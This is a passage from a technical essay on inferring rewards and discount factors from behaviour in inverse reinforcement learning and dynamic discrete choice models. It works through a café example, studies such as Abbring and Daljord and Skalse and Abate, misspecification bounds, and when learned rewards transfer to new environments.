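One of their examples is a petrol loyalty scheme that Rossi studied in 2018. A full tank is presumably just as useful to a customer with few points as to one with many, but the one with many is closer to a prize. Rossi found that people bought petrol more often as their points added up, which someone with γ = 0 would have no reason to do. Another example is Medicare Part D, the American insurance for prescription drugs. In the data that Abbring and Daljord describe, patients paid 25% of their drug costs until their spending for the year reached $2,510, and then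 paid the full cost until it reached $5,726, so a patient who cuts back shortly before reaching $2,510 is looking ahead.

To turn such a response into an estimate, suppose that σ = 1, that the anchor action is worth 0 everywhere, and that some other action brings the same reward in states s_1 and s_2. Then

(log-odds of the action in s_1) − (log-odds in s_2) = γ D(γ)

The log-odds are those of choosing the action over the anchor. D(γ) is the improvement in the person's prospects from taking the action instead of the anchor in s_1, minus the same improvement in s_2. The observer can compute D(γ) for any γ from the choice and transition probabilities, and then look for values of γ that solve the equation.

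Several values of γ may fit the same data, because D itself depends on γ. Abbring and Daljord construct a case with three states and two actions in which the person takes an action with probability 0.50 in one state and 0.49 in another. The log-odds differ by 0.04, and both γ = 0.34 and γ = 0.95 account for this exactly, because a large difference in prospects that is heavily discounted can have the same effect as a small one that is lightly discounted. They prove that, under a condition the observer can check in the data, only finitely many values of γ fit, apart from values arbitrarily close to 1.

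The answer is unique if one of the actions makes the past irrelevant, because D is then the same at every γ. Harold Zurcher's decision has this form, since a bus with a new engine starts again from zero whatever its mileage was. But the exclusion restriction would require a bus to cost the same to run at two different mileages, which Abbring and Daljord admit is questionable. In other cases choices contain no information about γ. If a firm can enter and leave a market for free, it can maximise each period's profit separately, however patient its owners are.

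An exclusion restriction can also be false, and the data won't always show that it is. Suppose an observer of the soft-optimal person in the table assumes that an evening at home is worth the same as a walk. The second row satisfies this assumption, so the observer infers a γ of 0.14 and gets a perfect fit. If the observer instead assumes that evenings at home and at the café are equally good, no γ below 1 fits, so the observer can reject the assumption. The reason for believing a restriction therefore matters at least as much as the fit. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) notes that applied studies using exclusion restrictions have also assumed a particular functional form for the reward, so their estimates of γ depend partly on that form.

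Inference is harder if the person may be present-biased. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2025) gives a reward t steps ahead the weight βγ^t for t of 1 or more, where a β below 1 makes everything after the present count less. Without restrictions, every pair of β and γ fits the behaviour of a sophisticated person, who foresees their own future bias. Two exclusion restrictions usually narrow the pairs down to a finite number. But in simulations the observer could estimate the product βγ precisely and neither factor well, because the two have almost the same effect in the equations. Abbring and colleagues suggest looking instead at whether people pay to restrict their own future options, as the sophisticated gym member would.

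### Learning the reward and γ together

Computer scientists studied the problem later. Giwa and Lee (2021), in *Estimation of Discount Factor in a Model-Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework*, believed they were the first to estimate both the reward and the discount factor γ in IRL. They assumed that the probability of a sequence of steps is proportional to the exponential of its discounted reward, and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Their algorithm adjusts the weights and γ together to make the observed sequences as likely as possible.

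Giwa and Lee tested their algorithm on simulated agents in three environments, including a five-by-five grid and a model of a car climbing a hill. In the grid, the estimated γ was generally within 0.02 of the true value when few places had a reward, and within 0.03 when many did. This is consistent with the negative result because the features restrict the reward. They acknowledge that different combinations of reward and γ can be equally likely under their model, especially when many places have a reward. The agents had a constant γ and a reward built from the right features, so the test shows that the algorithm can work when its assumptions hold, but provides little evidence about people.

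*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses the behaviour of several people instead of one. It assumes that they share a reward, which depends only on the state reached, but have different discount factors. Cao and colleagues had already shown that two people with known discount factors can be enough to determine a shared reward up to a constant. Yao and colleagues study the case where the discount factors are unknown too.

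If people are soft-optimal and share a reward, any guess at their discount factors gives a set of linear equations that the reward must satisfy. Each person adds one equation for every action in every state, but only one unknown per state, their soft value there. With enough people, a wrong guess will tend to leave no reward that satisfies all the equations.

Yao and colleagues tried this in three invented environments with three simulated experts in each. In one, the experts chose between a small reward nearby and a large one far away. They tried every combination of discount factors in steps of 0.01 and found a reward that all three experts could share only for the true combination. But with two experts in the simplest environment, every pair of discount factors they tried fitted, each with its own reward. About 40% of those rewards led to large errors in new tasks. They also developed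 a method for experts who always act optimally, which ranked the discount factors correctly but did not recover their values.

Rawat and Rust cite this work as showing that experts with different planning horizons identify both the reward and the discount factors. That seems too strong, because the result depends on the environment and the number of experts. In the café example, where the reward also depends on the action, no number of people would be enough. If moving is worth 0 and σ = 1, each soft-optimal person's log-odds of staying at the café exceed their log-odds of leaving home by the sum of the rewards for an evening in each place, which is the same for everyone. Each new person therefore adds only one new number and one new unknown, their own γ, so the observer always needs one more assumption. For example, two people with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, for whom home is worth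 1 and the café 2, behave exactly like two people with discount factors of 0.50 and 0.11, for whom home is worth 0.6 and the café 2.4.

The assumption of a shared reward is also hard to defend when the agents are people. Yao and colleagues give the example of intensive care units that differ in how quickly they take patients off ventilators, and interpret doing so sooner as a smaller γ. But the doctors might plan equally far ahead and disagree about how bad it is to take a patient off too early.

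### What applied researchers do

According to Hao and colleagues, most economists avoid the problem by choosing γ in advance, usually between 0.9 and 0.99. *Sequential Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Heterogeneity* (2026) models households that buy cola every nine days and sets γ to 0.99. *When do firms sell high durability products?* (2025), a study of light bulbs, also uses 0.99, "following the literature", but its time step is a month. The equivalent annual discount factors are 0.67 for cola and 0.89 for light bulbs. At least one of these must mismeasure impatience, unless people are much less patient about cola than about light bulbs.

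Economists could in principle estimate γ from how light-bulb buyers trade a higher price now against lower electricity bills later. The light-bulb study does not do this because buyers may not give future electricity costs their full attention. Someone who never thinks about the bill behaves much like someone who thinks about it and doesn't care, so economists who assumed full attention would mistake inattention for impatience.

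Hao and colleagues report that studies that estimate γ often find values below the usual range. Their method replaces exclusion restrictions with assumptions about the shape of the reward, for example that it rises with some quantity. Such assumptions may give only a range for γ. In the café table, an observer who assumes only that an evening at home is at least as good as a walk could conclude that γ is at least 0.14.

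Hao and colleagues applied the method to crop choices in Story County, Iowa, from 2012 to 2023. Farmers can plant corn in the same field year after year or rotate it with other crops, and a crop planted now affects what the field yields later. They sorted the fields into types with separate rewards and discount factors. For fields where corn followed corn about 40% of the time, they assumed that the payoff rises with market profitability and found that the discount factor γ lies between 0.681 and 0.848.

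If each step is a year, the estimate corresponds to an interest rate of between 18% and 47%. This implies far more impatience than the discount factor of 0.95, or about 5% interest, that many economists would have assumed. The estimate comes from real decisions with money at stake, but it relies on the assumed distribution of the shocks and on farmers having correct beliefs about prices. It also can't separate impatience from the chance that the process ends, for example because a farmer loses the lease on a rented field.

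## What happens when the assumed discount factor is wrong?

With γ = 0.4, the person in the café example stays at home forever, although an evening at the café is worth 2 and an evening at home only 1. Suppose an observer knows that the café is worth 2 and that moving is worth 0, but assumes that γ is 0.9. Someone with that γ would stay only if an evening at home were worth at least 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so the observer concludes that the person likes home nearly as much as the café, when in fact they are impatient. Assuming too low a γ makes home look worse than it is. A person with γ = 0.9 leaves at once, and an observer who assumes 0.4 concludes that home is worth at most 0.8.

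Noisy choices lead to the same kind of error. A soft-optimal person with γ = 0.4 and σ = 1 leaves home on 36% of evenings and returns from the café on 8%. An observer who assumes γ = 0.9, and knows that moving is worth 0, infers a reward of 1.28 for home and 1.72 for the café. With that knowledge, the inferred reward for home stays between 0.57 and 1.32 whatever γ the observer assumes. If the observer doesn't know what moving is worth, the error can be arbitrarily large.

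### Why the error can be unbounded

Potential shaping at a discount factor γ₁ adds γ₁Φ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward and leaves behaviour at γ₁ unchanged. To see what it does at another discount factor γ₂, we can split the addition into two parts:

γ₁Φ(s') − Φ(s) = [γ₂Φ(s') − Φ(s)] + (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s')

The part in square brackets is potential shaping at γ₂, so it doesn't change the behaviour of someone with that discount factor. The remaining term is an extra reward for arriving in s', which can change their behaviour. Since Φ can be any function of the state, this extra reward can be arbitrarily large, however close γ₁ and γ₂ are.

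The shaped café reward from earlier, with Φ = 0 at home and Φ = 10 at the café, gives 9 for going to the café and 1 for an evening in either place. At γ = 0.4, it is equivalent to the original reward plus a bonus of (0.9 − 0.4) × 10 = 5 for every step that ends at the café. A person with γ = 0.4 therefore goes to the café under the shaped reward, because going is worth 9.67 and staying at home for one more evening is worth 4.87. Under the original reward, the same person stays at home.

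Suppose two people both have γ = 0.9, one with the original reward and one with the shaped reward. They behave identically, so an observer who assumes γ = 0.4 infers the same reward for both. But at γ = 0.4, staying is better under one of their rewards and going is better under the other, so the inferred reward must be wrong about which action is better for at least one of them. An observer who correctly assumes γ = 0.9 can't tell these people apart either, but that matters less, because at γ = 0.9 their rewards rank all policies the same way.

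The observer can't fix this error by inferring the reward with a discount factor of 0.4 and then planning with the correct one, 0.9. Rewards that differ by potential shaping at 0.4 fit the data equally well under the observer's assumption, but they can lead to different plans at 0.9.

### Measuring the error

Being nearly right about γ does not guarantee that an observer will infer a nearly correct reward. Skalse and Abate (2024) proved this in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* by measuring the size of the error in the inferred reward. Their earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), required the inferred reward to rank all policies in the same order as the true one or, in a weaker version, to have the same optimal policies. This strict test treats small and large errors alike, so it could not show whether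 a small error in γ leads to only a small error in the reward.

They could not use the ordinary distance between two lists of rewards. Multiplying every reward by 100 produces a distant list but the same ranking of policies, while rewards of 0.001 and −0.001 are close together but can rank policies in opposite orders. They used the STARC distance instead, which depends on a discount factor and on transition probabilities. To compute it:

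1. For each reward, consider every reward that differs from it only by potential shaping and next-state redistribution, and take the one with the smallest sum of squares.
2. Divide it by its length, the square root of that sum, unless it is zero.
3. Take half the straight-line distance between the two results.

The distance between two rewards ranges from 0 to 1, and it is 0 if and only if they rank all policies the same way. The distance between the original and shaped café rewards is 0 at γ = 0.9 but 0.43 at γ = 0.4.

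Skalse and Abate's theorem covers any rule of behaviour that potential shaping leaves unchanged, including the optimal, Boltzmann-rational and soft-optimal rules. If the observer's γ differs even slightly from the person's, and actions can affect the next state, the observer cannot guarantee that the inferred reward will be within any distance below 0.5 of the true one. This holds whichever discount factor we use to measure the distance.

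The café example shows where the 0.5 comes from. Suppose two people have γ = 0.9, one with the original reward shaped by Φ = 10 at the café and the other with it shaped by Φ = −10. They behave identically, but at γ = 0.4 their rewards are 0.95 apart. Any single reward inferred from their behaviour must therefore be at least 0.475 away from one of them. As the magnitude of Φ grows, the two rewards become almost exact opposites, so their distance approaches 1 and the unavoidable error approaches 0.5.

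Skalse and Abate describe rewards at a distance of 0.5 as nearly orthogonal. By their definition, though, a distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, and a right angle would give 0.71. An error of 0.5 is large, but a reward at that distance is still related to the true reward.

A wrong temperature σ is harmless by the same measure, because it changes only the scale of the inferred rewards. Guessing γ is therefore riskier than guessing σ, and Skalse and Abate note that estimates of how fast people discount the future vary widely.

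### What limits the error in practice

The theorem concerns the worst case among all possible rewards. Suppose the person has γ = 0.9 and the observer assumes 0.89. Φ at the café would have to be 500 to produce a bonus of 5 there. The person would then get a reward of 450 for walking to the café, −48 for each evening there and −500 for walking home. An observer who finds these rewards implausible can give them a low prior probability.

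The range of the rewards also limits the size of the bonus. If every reward in the café example is between −2 and 2, then at γ = 0.9 the difference in Φ between the café and home can't exceed about 2.1. The bonus for arriving at the café instead of home is therefore at most 0.021 with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, but can reach 1.05 with 0.9 and 0.4. A person with γ = 0.4 leaves home if the bonus is more than 0.2, so only a large mistake about γ can reverse the conclusion.

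This protection can be much weaker in a larger environment. If all rewards are between −M and M, shaping can change each one by at most 2M, so Φ can be as large as 2M/(1 − γ), or 200M at γ = 0.99. An error of 0.01 in γ could then add as much as 2M to the reward for a step, which is the full range of possible rewards.

Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the set of possible rewards may avoid their negative result, as long as the true reward remains in the set. It therefore seems that only knowledge about the person beyond their behaviour can protect an observer against a wrong γ.

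The STARC distance is also a strict standard. Skalse and Abate prove that, even if γ is correct, an arbitrarily small error in the observed policy can lead to a large error in the reward. This is partly because the distance does not measure how strong preferences are. If choices are noisy, a person who very slightly prefers the café behaves almost exactly like one who very slightly prefers home, yet the distance between their rewards can be the maximum possible. An observer who confused these two people would be seriously wrong about which place the person prefers, but might do little harm by acting on that mistake.

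Some experiments support a more hopeful view. Skalse and Abate report that Chan and colleagues (2021) tested IRL with many models of behaviour from psychology. Wrong models could lead to large errors in the inferred reward, but making the model more accurate reduced the errors. This is consistent with the theorem, because errors can usually shrink without being guaranteed to do so every time.

A wrong γ may not matter if the observer only wants to reproduce the behaviour. In the opening example, an observer who assumes γ = 0.9 might infer a reward of 1.9 for home. Planning with these two values, the observer correctly predicts that the person stays. The errors in γ and the reward cancel as long as the observer uses both values together and the environment doesn't change.

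The errors in the discount factor and the inferred reward no longer cancel if the observer changes only one of them. For example, an adviser who wants to know what the person would choose if they were more patient might plan for them with γ = 0.95. Under the inferred reward, going and never leaving are both worth 38, so the adviser would see no reason to encourage the trip. Under the true reward, never leaving is worth only 20.

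The same problem affects comparisons between policies even when the original γ was right. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* points out that behaviour generally does not determine the difference in value between two policies at a discount factor other than the one that governs it. In the café example with γ = 0.9, leaving at once is worth 8 more than never leaving under both the original and the shaped reward. At γ = 0.4, it is worth 0.33 less under the original reward but 8 more under the shaped one.

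### Why a shorter horizon can help

The arguments so far assume unlimited data. When data are scarce, an observer may do better by deliberately assuming a γ below the true one. Jiang and colleagues (2015) studied a similar idea in planning, where the reward is known but the transition probabilities are estimated from samples. They examined how the best planning horizon depends on the accuracy of the estimated model. In *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025) studied the case where an observer must infer the reward from a few demonstrations.

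They suppose that an expert acts optimally with a true discount factor γ₀, and that the observer infers a reward and plans with a discount factor γ̂. They measure the loss by using the true reward and γ₀ to evaluate the observer's policy, and taking its largest shortfall from the expert's value in any state. If rewards are between 0 and M, their bound on the loss, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ, is

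loss ≤ [2M/(1 − γ̂)²] √(log(|S||Π|/δ)/(2N)) + M(γ₀ − γ̂)/[(1 − γ₀)(1 − γ̂)]

Here N is the number of observed choices, |S| is the number of states and |Π| is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ̂. The first term comes from errors in the inferred reward, and it shrinks as the data increase and grows with γ̂. The second term comes from planning with the wrong γ, and it falls to zero as γ̂ approaches γ₀. An intermediate γ̂ can therefore give the smallest sum of the two terms.

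Xu and colleagues explain the first term as overfitting, which means fitting chance features of a small sample instead of the underlying pattern. They argue that more policies could be optimal with a longer horizon, so there are more ways to fit a few observations by chance. According to their theorem, only one policy can be optimal at γ = 0, and the number grows with γ.

But this count seems to need a stronger assumption than they state. They require each reward to have a single best immediate action in every state, but don't require that action to be the same for all rewards. If it can differ, then for any deterministic policy we can choose a reward that gives 1 for that policy's actions and 0 for all others. That policy is then optimal at γ = 0, so every deterministic policy is already counted at the shortest horizon, and a longer horizon can't add any.

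Xu and colleagues prove that at least one of the rewards that fit the estimated policy is close to the true reward, but an algorithm could still choose one that fits equally well and isn't close.

The bound is also too loose for choosing γ̂. With γ₀ = 0.99 and M = 1, no policy can lose more than 100. In an environment with 100 states and δ = 0.05, an observer would need at least about 600,000 observations for the bound to guarantee a loss of 50 or less, whatever γ̂ they chose. The bound suggests that a trade-off might exist, but it is weaker evidence of where the best compromise lies.

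Xu and colleagues tested this more directly in experiments with four kinds of simulated task, all with a true γ of 0.99. Two were grids, one with 100 squares and four rewarded goals and the other with 225 squares and six goals. In the other two, the reward depended on nearby objects, either linearly or non-linearly. For each task they generated ten environments and varied the number of demonstrated choices. They varied the assumed γ in a linear-programming method based on Ng and Russell's, and the number of steps in the planning horizon in a maximum entropy method.

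In the experiments, the observer chose γ̂ by cross-validation, without knowing the true discount factor or the true reward. It inferred a reward from 80% of the demonstrated choices at each of 20 discount factors, drawn at random between 0 and 0.99. It then kept the discount factor whose policy made the fewest mistakes on the remaining 20%.

In all four tasks and with every amount of data, both methods did best with a horizon shorter than the true one. With few demonstrations, the number of states in which the inferred policy differed from the expert's typically fell as γ̂ rose, then increased sharply as γ̂ rose further. Choosing γ̂ by cross-validation worked almost as well as choosing it with access to the expert's action in every state, and clearly better than using the true γ of 0.99. The search didn't include values above 0.99, so the experiments can't show whether overestimating γ would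 ever help.

The best γ̂ started high, fell as the number of demonstrations increased, and then rose again. Xu and colleagues suggest that with very few demonstrations, a long horizon helps the observer work out what the expert would do in states where they haven't been seen. With more data, this benefit matters less than overfitting, until there are enough data to make overfitting less of a problem too. The explanation is plausible, but we wouldn't have expected the initial fall from the bound alone.

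With plenty of data, the linear-programming method also made few mistakes at very low values of γ̂. Xu and colleagues explain that it could match the expert's choices step by step, so accounting for later consequences added little. The method imitated the expert well, but we learn almost nothing from this about what the expert wanted, because at γ = 0, for any policy, some reward fits it.

These results are compatible with Skalse and Abate's theorem because the two papers measure success differently. Xu and colleagues count how often the inferred policy matches the expert's action in the same environment, while Skalse and Abate ask whether the inferred reward is close to the true one. A γ̂ that is too low can improve the match by making the policy less sensitive to errors in the reward, but the inferred reward can still misrepresent the expert's preferences. If cross-validation selects 0.8,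 we shouldn't conclude that the expert's own γ is 0.8, or use the inferred reward with γ = 0.99 as if it were the expert's.

### How much γ matters in data on people

Simulations can't show how sensitive estimates are to the assumed discount factor, γ, for real people. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* provides some evidence by reanalysing two sets of survey data with γ set to 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99. Both analyses assume soft-optimal behaviour and allow a flexible reward function.

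The first data set, which Gilleskie studied in 1998, covers 731 episodes of illness among employed Americans in 1987. On each day of an illness, the person chooses whether to go to work and whether to see a doctor. The reanalysis predicts what would happen if people couldn't see a doctor during the first three days. It also estimates the reward for each choice at the start of an illness, assuming that working without seeing a doctor is always worth 0.

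| Estimate | γ = 0.90 | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.99 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change in discounted doctor visits | −0.225 | −0.225 | −0.232 |
| Change in value | 0.383 | 0.379 | 0.409 |
| Reward for working and seeing a doctor | −1.51 | −1.32 | −1.05 |
| Reward for a day off without a doctor | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| Reward for a day off and seeing a doctor | −1.56 | −1.09 | −0.40 |

Neither the predicted effect on doctor visits nor the change in value depends much on γ. The change in value is positive only because these values leave out the entropy bonus or, on the economists' reading, the unrecorded reasons for each choice. If we included them, removing an option could not make a soft-optimal person better off, so the positive change doesn't mean that people would benefit from losing access to a doctor.

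The second data set, from Hotz and Miller's 1993 study of contraception, follows 2,104 couples who each make one choice a year. The reanalysis predicts that removing the option of sterilisation would have almost no effect on births at any of the three discount factors, mainly because couples would switch to temporary contraception. The estimated change in value depends somewhat more on the discount factor, rising from 0.352 at γ = 0.90 to 0.441 at γ = 0.99.

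The rewards in the illness data change much more. The estimated reward for a day off without seeing a doctor is almost five times as large at γ = 0.99 as at 0.90. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.08 to 0.43 at γ = 0.90, and from 0.35 to 1.37 at γ = 0.99. Only the estimate at γ = 0.99 is clear evidence that people preferred a day off to a day at work. Both intervals are calculated with γ fixed, so they don't include the uncertainty about γ.

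The three discount factors may also be too low for these data. Each step in the illness model is one day, and a yearly discount factor of 0.95 corresponds to 0.99986 per day, which is higher than all three. If γ is meant to measure ordinary impatience, the estimates at 0.99 are probably the most relevant, and the true reward for a day off could be higher than those estimates.

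## When does a reward learned in one environment hold in another?

People change what they do when circumstances change, so their past behaviour can be a poor guide to how they would respond to something new. The economist Robert Lucas made this objection in 1976 to models economists used to judge new policies. One reply is to infer the reward, hope that it stays the same when the environment changes, and work out what the person would then do. This use of a learned reward is an example of transfer.

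Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars heavily. The tax has varied so little that researchers can't tell from past data what a cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) therefore inferred car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax and simulated other tax rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars with a higher tax on petrol would make most Danes better off, raise more revenue from cars and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. These predictions depend on car owners' preferences staying the same after the reform.

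### An unreliable trip

Suppose the trip from home to the café now succeeds only 5% of the time, and otherwise the person ends up at home. The rewards and γ = 0.9 are unchanged, and the person chooses optimally. Staying at home for good is worth 10. Setting out once, then staying home for good if the trip fails, is worth 0.9 × (0.05 × 20 + 0.95 × 10) = 9.45, so the person stays home. They would set out only if the chance of success were above one in nine.

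An observer who learned the reward when every trip succeeded may have learned the shaped version, which gives 9 for going to the café, 1 for an evening in either place and −10 for returning. This version fits the old behaviour perfectly. But if the observer gives the person 9 for setting out, whether or not they arrive, then in the new environment going is worth 81.8 and staying is worth 74.6. The best plan under this reward is to set out every evening and, after the occasional success, go straight home to set out again. Under the true reward that plan is worth nothing, because the person spends every evening walking.

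The observer was wrong to store the reward as R(s,a). Potential shaping adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s), which is 9 for a trip that arrives but 0 for one that ends back at home. If the observer stores the reward as R(s,a,s'), setting out brings 9 × 0.05 = 0.45 on average, so going is worth 9.45 and staying 10, as under the true reward. Giving 9 to failed trips as well was a next-state redistribution, which was harmless only as long as no trip failed.

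| Change to the reward | If only γ changes | If only the transition probabilities change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Potential shaping | Can alter behaviour | Leaves behaviour the same |
| Next-state redistribution | Leaves behaviour the same | Can alter behaviour |

An observer who stores the reward by next state still doesn't know what a failed trip is worth. Call this reward x. The true x is 0, but, as we saw, any number fits the old behaviour. In the new environment, this reward adds 0.95x to the value of going, so the person sets out if x is above 0.58. When the trip was reliable, someone who enjoys the walk for its own sake behaved the same as someone who only wants the coffee, but in the new environment only the first would go.

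### Wrong transition probabilities

The inferred reward can be as far off as it was with a wrong γ. If the probabilities of the next states after some action differ between two environments, we can find a bonus for those next states that averages zero in the first environment but not in the second. Suppose two people start with the same reward, and we add a large multiple of the bonus to one person's reward and subtract it from the other's. They still behave identically in the first environment, but in the second their rewards become almost exact opposites as the multiple grows. The unavoidable error in STARC distance therefore approaches 0.5.

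This is again the worst case, but limiting the size of the rewards helps less here than it did with γ. An x just over 0.58 is enough to change the person's choice, well within the range from −2 to 2 that protected the observer against small errors in γ.

The same problem arises if the environment never changes but the observer is wrong about it. Suppose the trip has always succeeded 5 times in 100 and the observer thinks it always succeeds. An optimal person stays at home, and the observer concludes that home is worth at least 1.8, just as they did when they overestimated γ. So a person who never goes out might be impatient, love being at home or have an unreliable bus, and the observer can't tell which from their choices alone. In this case the observer can find the mistake by recording where people end up. Skalse and Abate report that Viano and colleagues studied wrong transition probabilities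 in 2021 and proposed an algorithm that is meant to be less sensitive to them.

### Learning from two environments

A change of environment can also help the observer identify the reward. Cao and colleagues prove that the observer can identify a reward R(s,a) up to a constant from the behaviour of two soft-optimal people who share it, if the two face sufficiently different environments or have different discount factors. The observer must know the discount factors, the temperature and both sets of transition probabilities.

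In each environment, the inversion formula expresses the reward in terms of the policy, which the observer knows, and the unknown value function. The reward is the same in both environments, so the two expressions must be equal. This gives |A||S| equations, one for each action in each state, for the 2|S| unknown values of the two value functions. At least one unknown always remains, because adding a constant to every reward doesn't change behaviour.

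Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a condition that a computer can check. Let P₁ₐ and P₂ₐ be the matrices of transition probabilities for action a in the two environments, and I the identity matrix. For each action, put I − γ₁P₁ₐ and I − γ₂P₂ₐ side by side, and stack the results for all the actions. The reward is identified up to a constant if and only if

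rank of the stacked matrix = 2|S| − 1

The rank is the number of independent equations. Two states and two actions give four equations in four unknowns, and three of the equations have to be independent.

The two versions of the café example meet this condition. With σ = 1, the soft-optimal person leaves home on 59% of evenings when the trip is reliable and sets out on 33% when it isn't. They return from the café on 3.4% of evenings in the first case but only 0.06% in the second, since it would take them so long to get back. Write V₁ and V₂ for the soft values with the reliable and the unreliable trip. The reward for staying at home is the same in both, so

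log 0.413 + 0.1V₁(H) = log 0.674 + 0.1V₂(H)

and V₁(H) is 4.90 higher than V₂(H). The same calculation for staying at the café shows that V₁(C) is 0.34 higher than V₂(C). The equation for going out links the two places:

log 0.587 + V₁(H) − 0.9V₁(C) = log 0.326 + V₂(H) − 0.9[0.05V₂(C) + 0.95V₂(H)]

Substituting the first two results gives V₂(C) − V₂(H) = 6.06. The inversion formula then shows that an evening at the café is worth 1 more than an evening at home and 2 more than a walk in either direction, which is correct. The observer didn't have to assume that moving is worth 0.

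The fourth equation, for returning home, contains nothing new if the reward really is the same in both environments. The observer can therefore use it as a test of that assumption, but it's a weak one. Suppose the person finds a failed trip frustrating, so that it has a reward of −1. The average reward for setting out then falls from 0 to −0.95 when the trip becomes unreliable. The return equation still holds, because nothing about returning has changed, and the observer finds a reward that fits both records perfectly:

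| Action | True reward | Inferred reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stay at home | 1 | 1 |
| Set out for the café | 0 on arrival, −1 otherwise | −1 |
| Stay at the café | 2 | 2.11 |
| Return home | 0 | 1.11 |

The observer now believes that this person enjoys walking home. If the road home closed, and anyone who left the café ended up back there without minding, the observer would expect the person to set off on 27% of evenings, but the person would actually do so on 12%.

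This can happen because the theorem assumes that the reward depends only on the state and action. If the reward can also depend on the next state, potential shaping leaves behaviour the same in every environment with the same γ, so observing more of these environments can't rule it out. Whether the theorem applies can therefore depend on what an "action" includes. For example, if a person's reward for setting out is partly their enjoyment of arriving, that reward changes with the odds of arriving, even if their tastes don't.

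It is easier to believe that the reward is the same in both environments if the observer watches one person before and after a change, as Rolland and colleagues suggest, than if the observer compares two people. Even then, the person's tastes may shift in the meantime, and the person has to know that the odds have changed.

### Other sources of variation

The rank condition is simpler with two discount factors and a single environment. Rolland and colleagues subtract each other action's transition matrix from that of one chosen action, stack the differences, and require the result to have rank |S| − 1. The café example meets this condition because the difference between staying and moving has rank 1. The earlier finding that no number of people would be enough in this example still holds, because it assumed that the observer didn't know anyone's discount factor.

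It's hard to think of many situations where an observer would know two people's discount factors but not their shared reward. A more natural case might be the person whose employer starts transferring people to other cities less often. The observer could calculate how much the person's γ rises, while what the person enjoys about an evening presumably stays the same.

An observer can also use a deadline in place of a second environment. Kim and colleagues showed this in 2021 for deterministic environments, and Cao and colleagues extended it to environments with chance. Suppose the observer knows that the soft-optimal person has two evenings left and that nothing follows them. On the last evening only the immediate reward matters, so the person's probability of leaving home, 0.27, shows that staying is worth 1 more than going. A similar comparison shows that staying at the café is worth 2 more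 than returning. On the evening before, the person leaves home with probability 0.43. The log-odds of going are 0.73 higher than on the last evening, and dividing by γ shows that starting the last evening at the café is worth 0.81 more than starting it at home. We would expect this difference if the two walks were worth the same, so the observer can infer that they are instead of assuming it.

The observer has to see many such endings to estimate the probabilities. The reward must also stay the same as the deadline approaches, but people may well want different things on the last night of a holiday than on the first.

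Alternatively, the observer can assume that the reward depends only on the state. They can then infer directly from the person's choices how the person values the next states. For example, a soft-optimal person with γ = 0.9 might get a reward of 1 at home and 2 at the café, whatever they do in either place. From both, they would choose the café next 71% of the time. Dividing the log-odds of 0.9 by γ gives the difference of 1 between the rewards, so the observer needs only one environment.

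Fu and colleagues proved a result of this kind in 2018. According to Cao and colleagues, its conditions leave the precise role of the choice of actions unclear, and on some readings they are too weak. In their own version, two states are linked if the person can reach both from the same state by choosing suitable actions, or if a chain of such links connects them. If transitions are deterministic, the observer can identify a state-only reward up to a constant exactly when all the states are linked. The same holds for random transitions if each state offers enough different actions.

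Home and the café are linked because the person can reach either from home. Suppose instead that someone alternates between daytime and evening states, with a choice of places in each. No state leads to both a daytime and an evening state, so the two groups aren't linked. At γ = 0.9, we could add 9 to the reward for every evening state and subtract 10 from the reward for every daytime state without changing any choice, because the 10 subtracted the next day is discounted to 9 and cancels the 9 added in the evening. The observer can tell which evening states the person prefers, but not whether they prefer evenings to days.

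### How different the environments must be

Two environments can satisfy a rank condition and still be too similar to be useful in practice. If the trip succeeds with probability p in the second environment, the observer finds the gap between V₂(C) and V₂(H) by dividing a combination of log-probabilities by 0.9(1 − p). This divisor falls from 0.855 at p = 0.05 to 0.09 at p = 0.9, so the same sampling error would distort the result 9.5 times as much. At p = 1 the environments are identical and the calculation fails.

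A finer measure compares the sets of reward changes that an observer cannot detect in each environment. If the sets are nearly the same, a second environment adds little information about the reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) measures the angles between these sets, following Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024). It cites the same work for the related point that a reward learned in one environment transfers to another only if what the observer can identify about the reward overlaps enough between the two environments.

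A tiny error in the estimated transition probabilities can also make dependent equations look independent. Rolland and colleagues give a condition that rules this out. It uses the second-smallest singular value of the estimated stacked matrix, which shows how close the matrix is to losing another independent equation. Suppose every estimated transition matrix is within ε of the true one, meaning that the results of applying the two matrices to any vector differ by at most ε times the vector's length. The true environments then meet the rank condition if the singular value is larger than ε√(2|A|) times the larger γ. For the two café environments the singular value is about 0.14, so the observer can be sure that they meet the rank condition if the estimated chance of a successful trip is within about five percentage points of the truth. This guarantees that the reward is identifiable, but an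 observer with little data could still estimate it badly.

Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of people and environments is enough to identify the reward if the state includes something that changes on its own, such as the weather. Adding 5 to every reward on rainy evenings wouldn't change the person's behaviour, because nothing they do affects the rain. This ambiguity seems harmless for predicting what they do at the café, but it would matter for predicting whether they would move to a drier city, because moving would change the weather they experience.

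### Predictions that don't need the whole reward

The observer may need to predict behaviour in only one new environment. Rolland and colleagues say that two environments generalise to a third if every reward compatible with the behaviour in the first two also leads to the right policy in the third. They prove that this holds exactly when watching someone in the third environment would teach the observer nothing more about the reward. The observer can check this in advance by comparing the ranks of two matrices.

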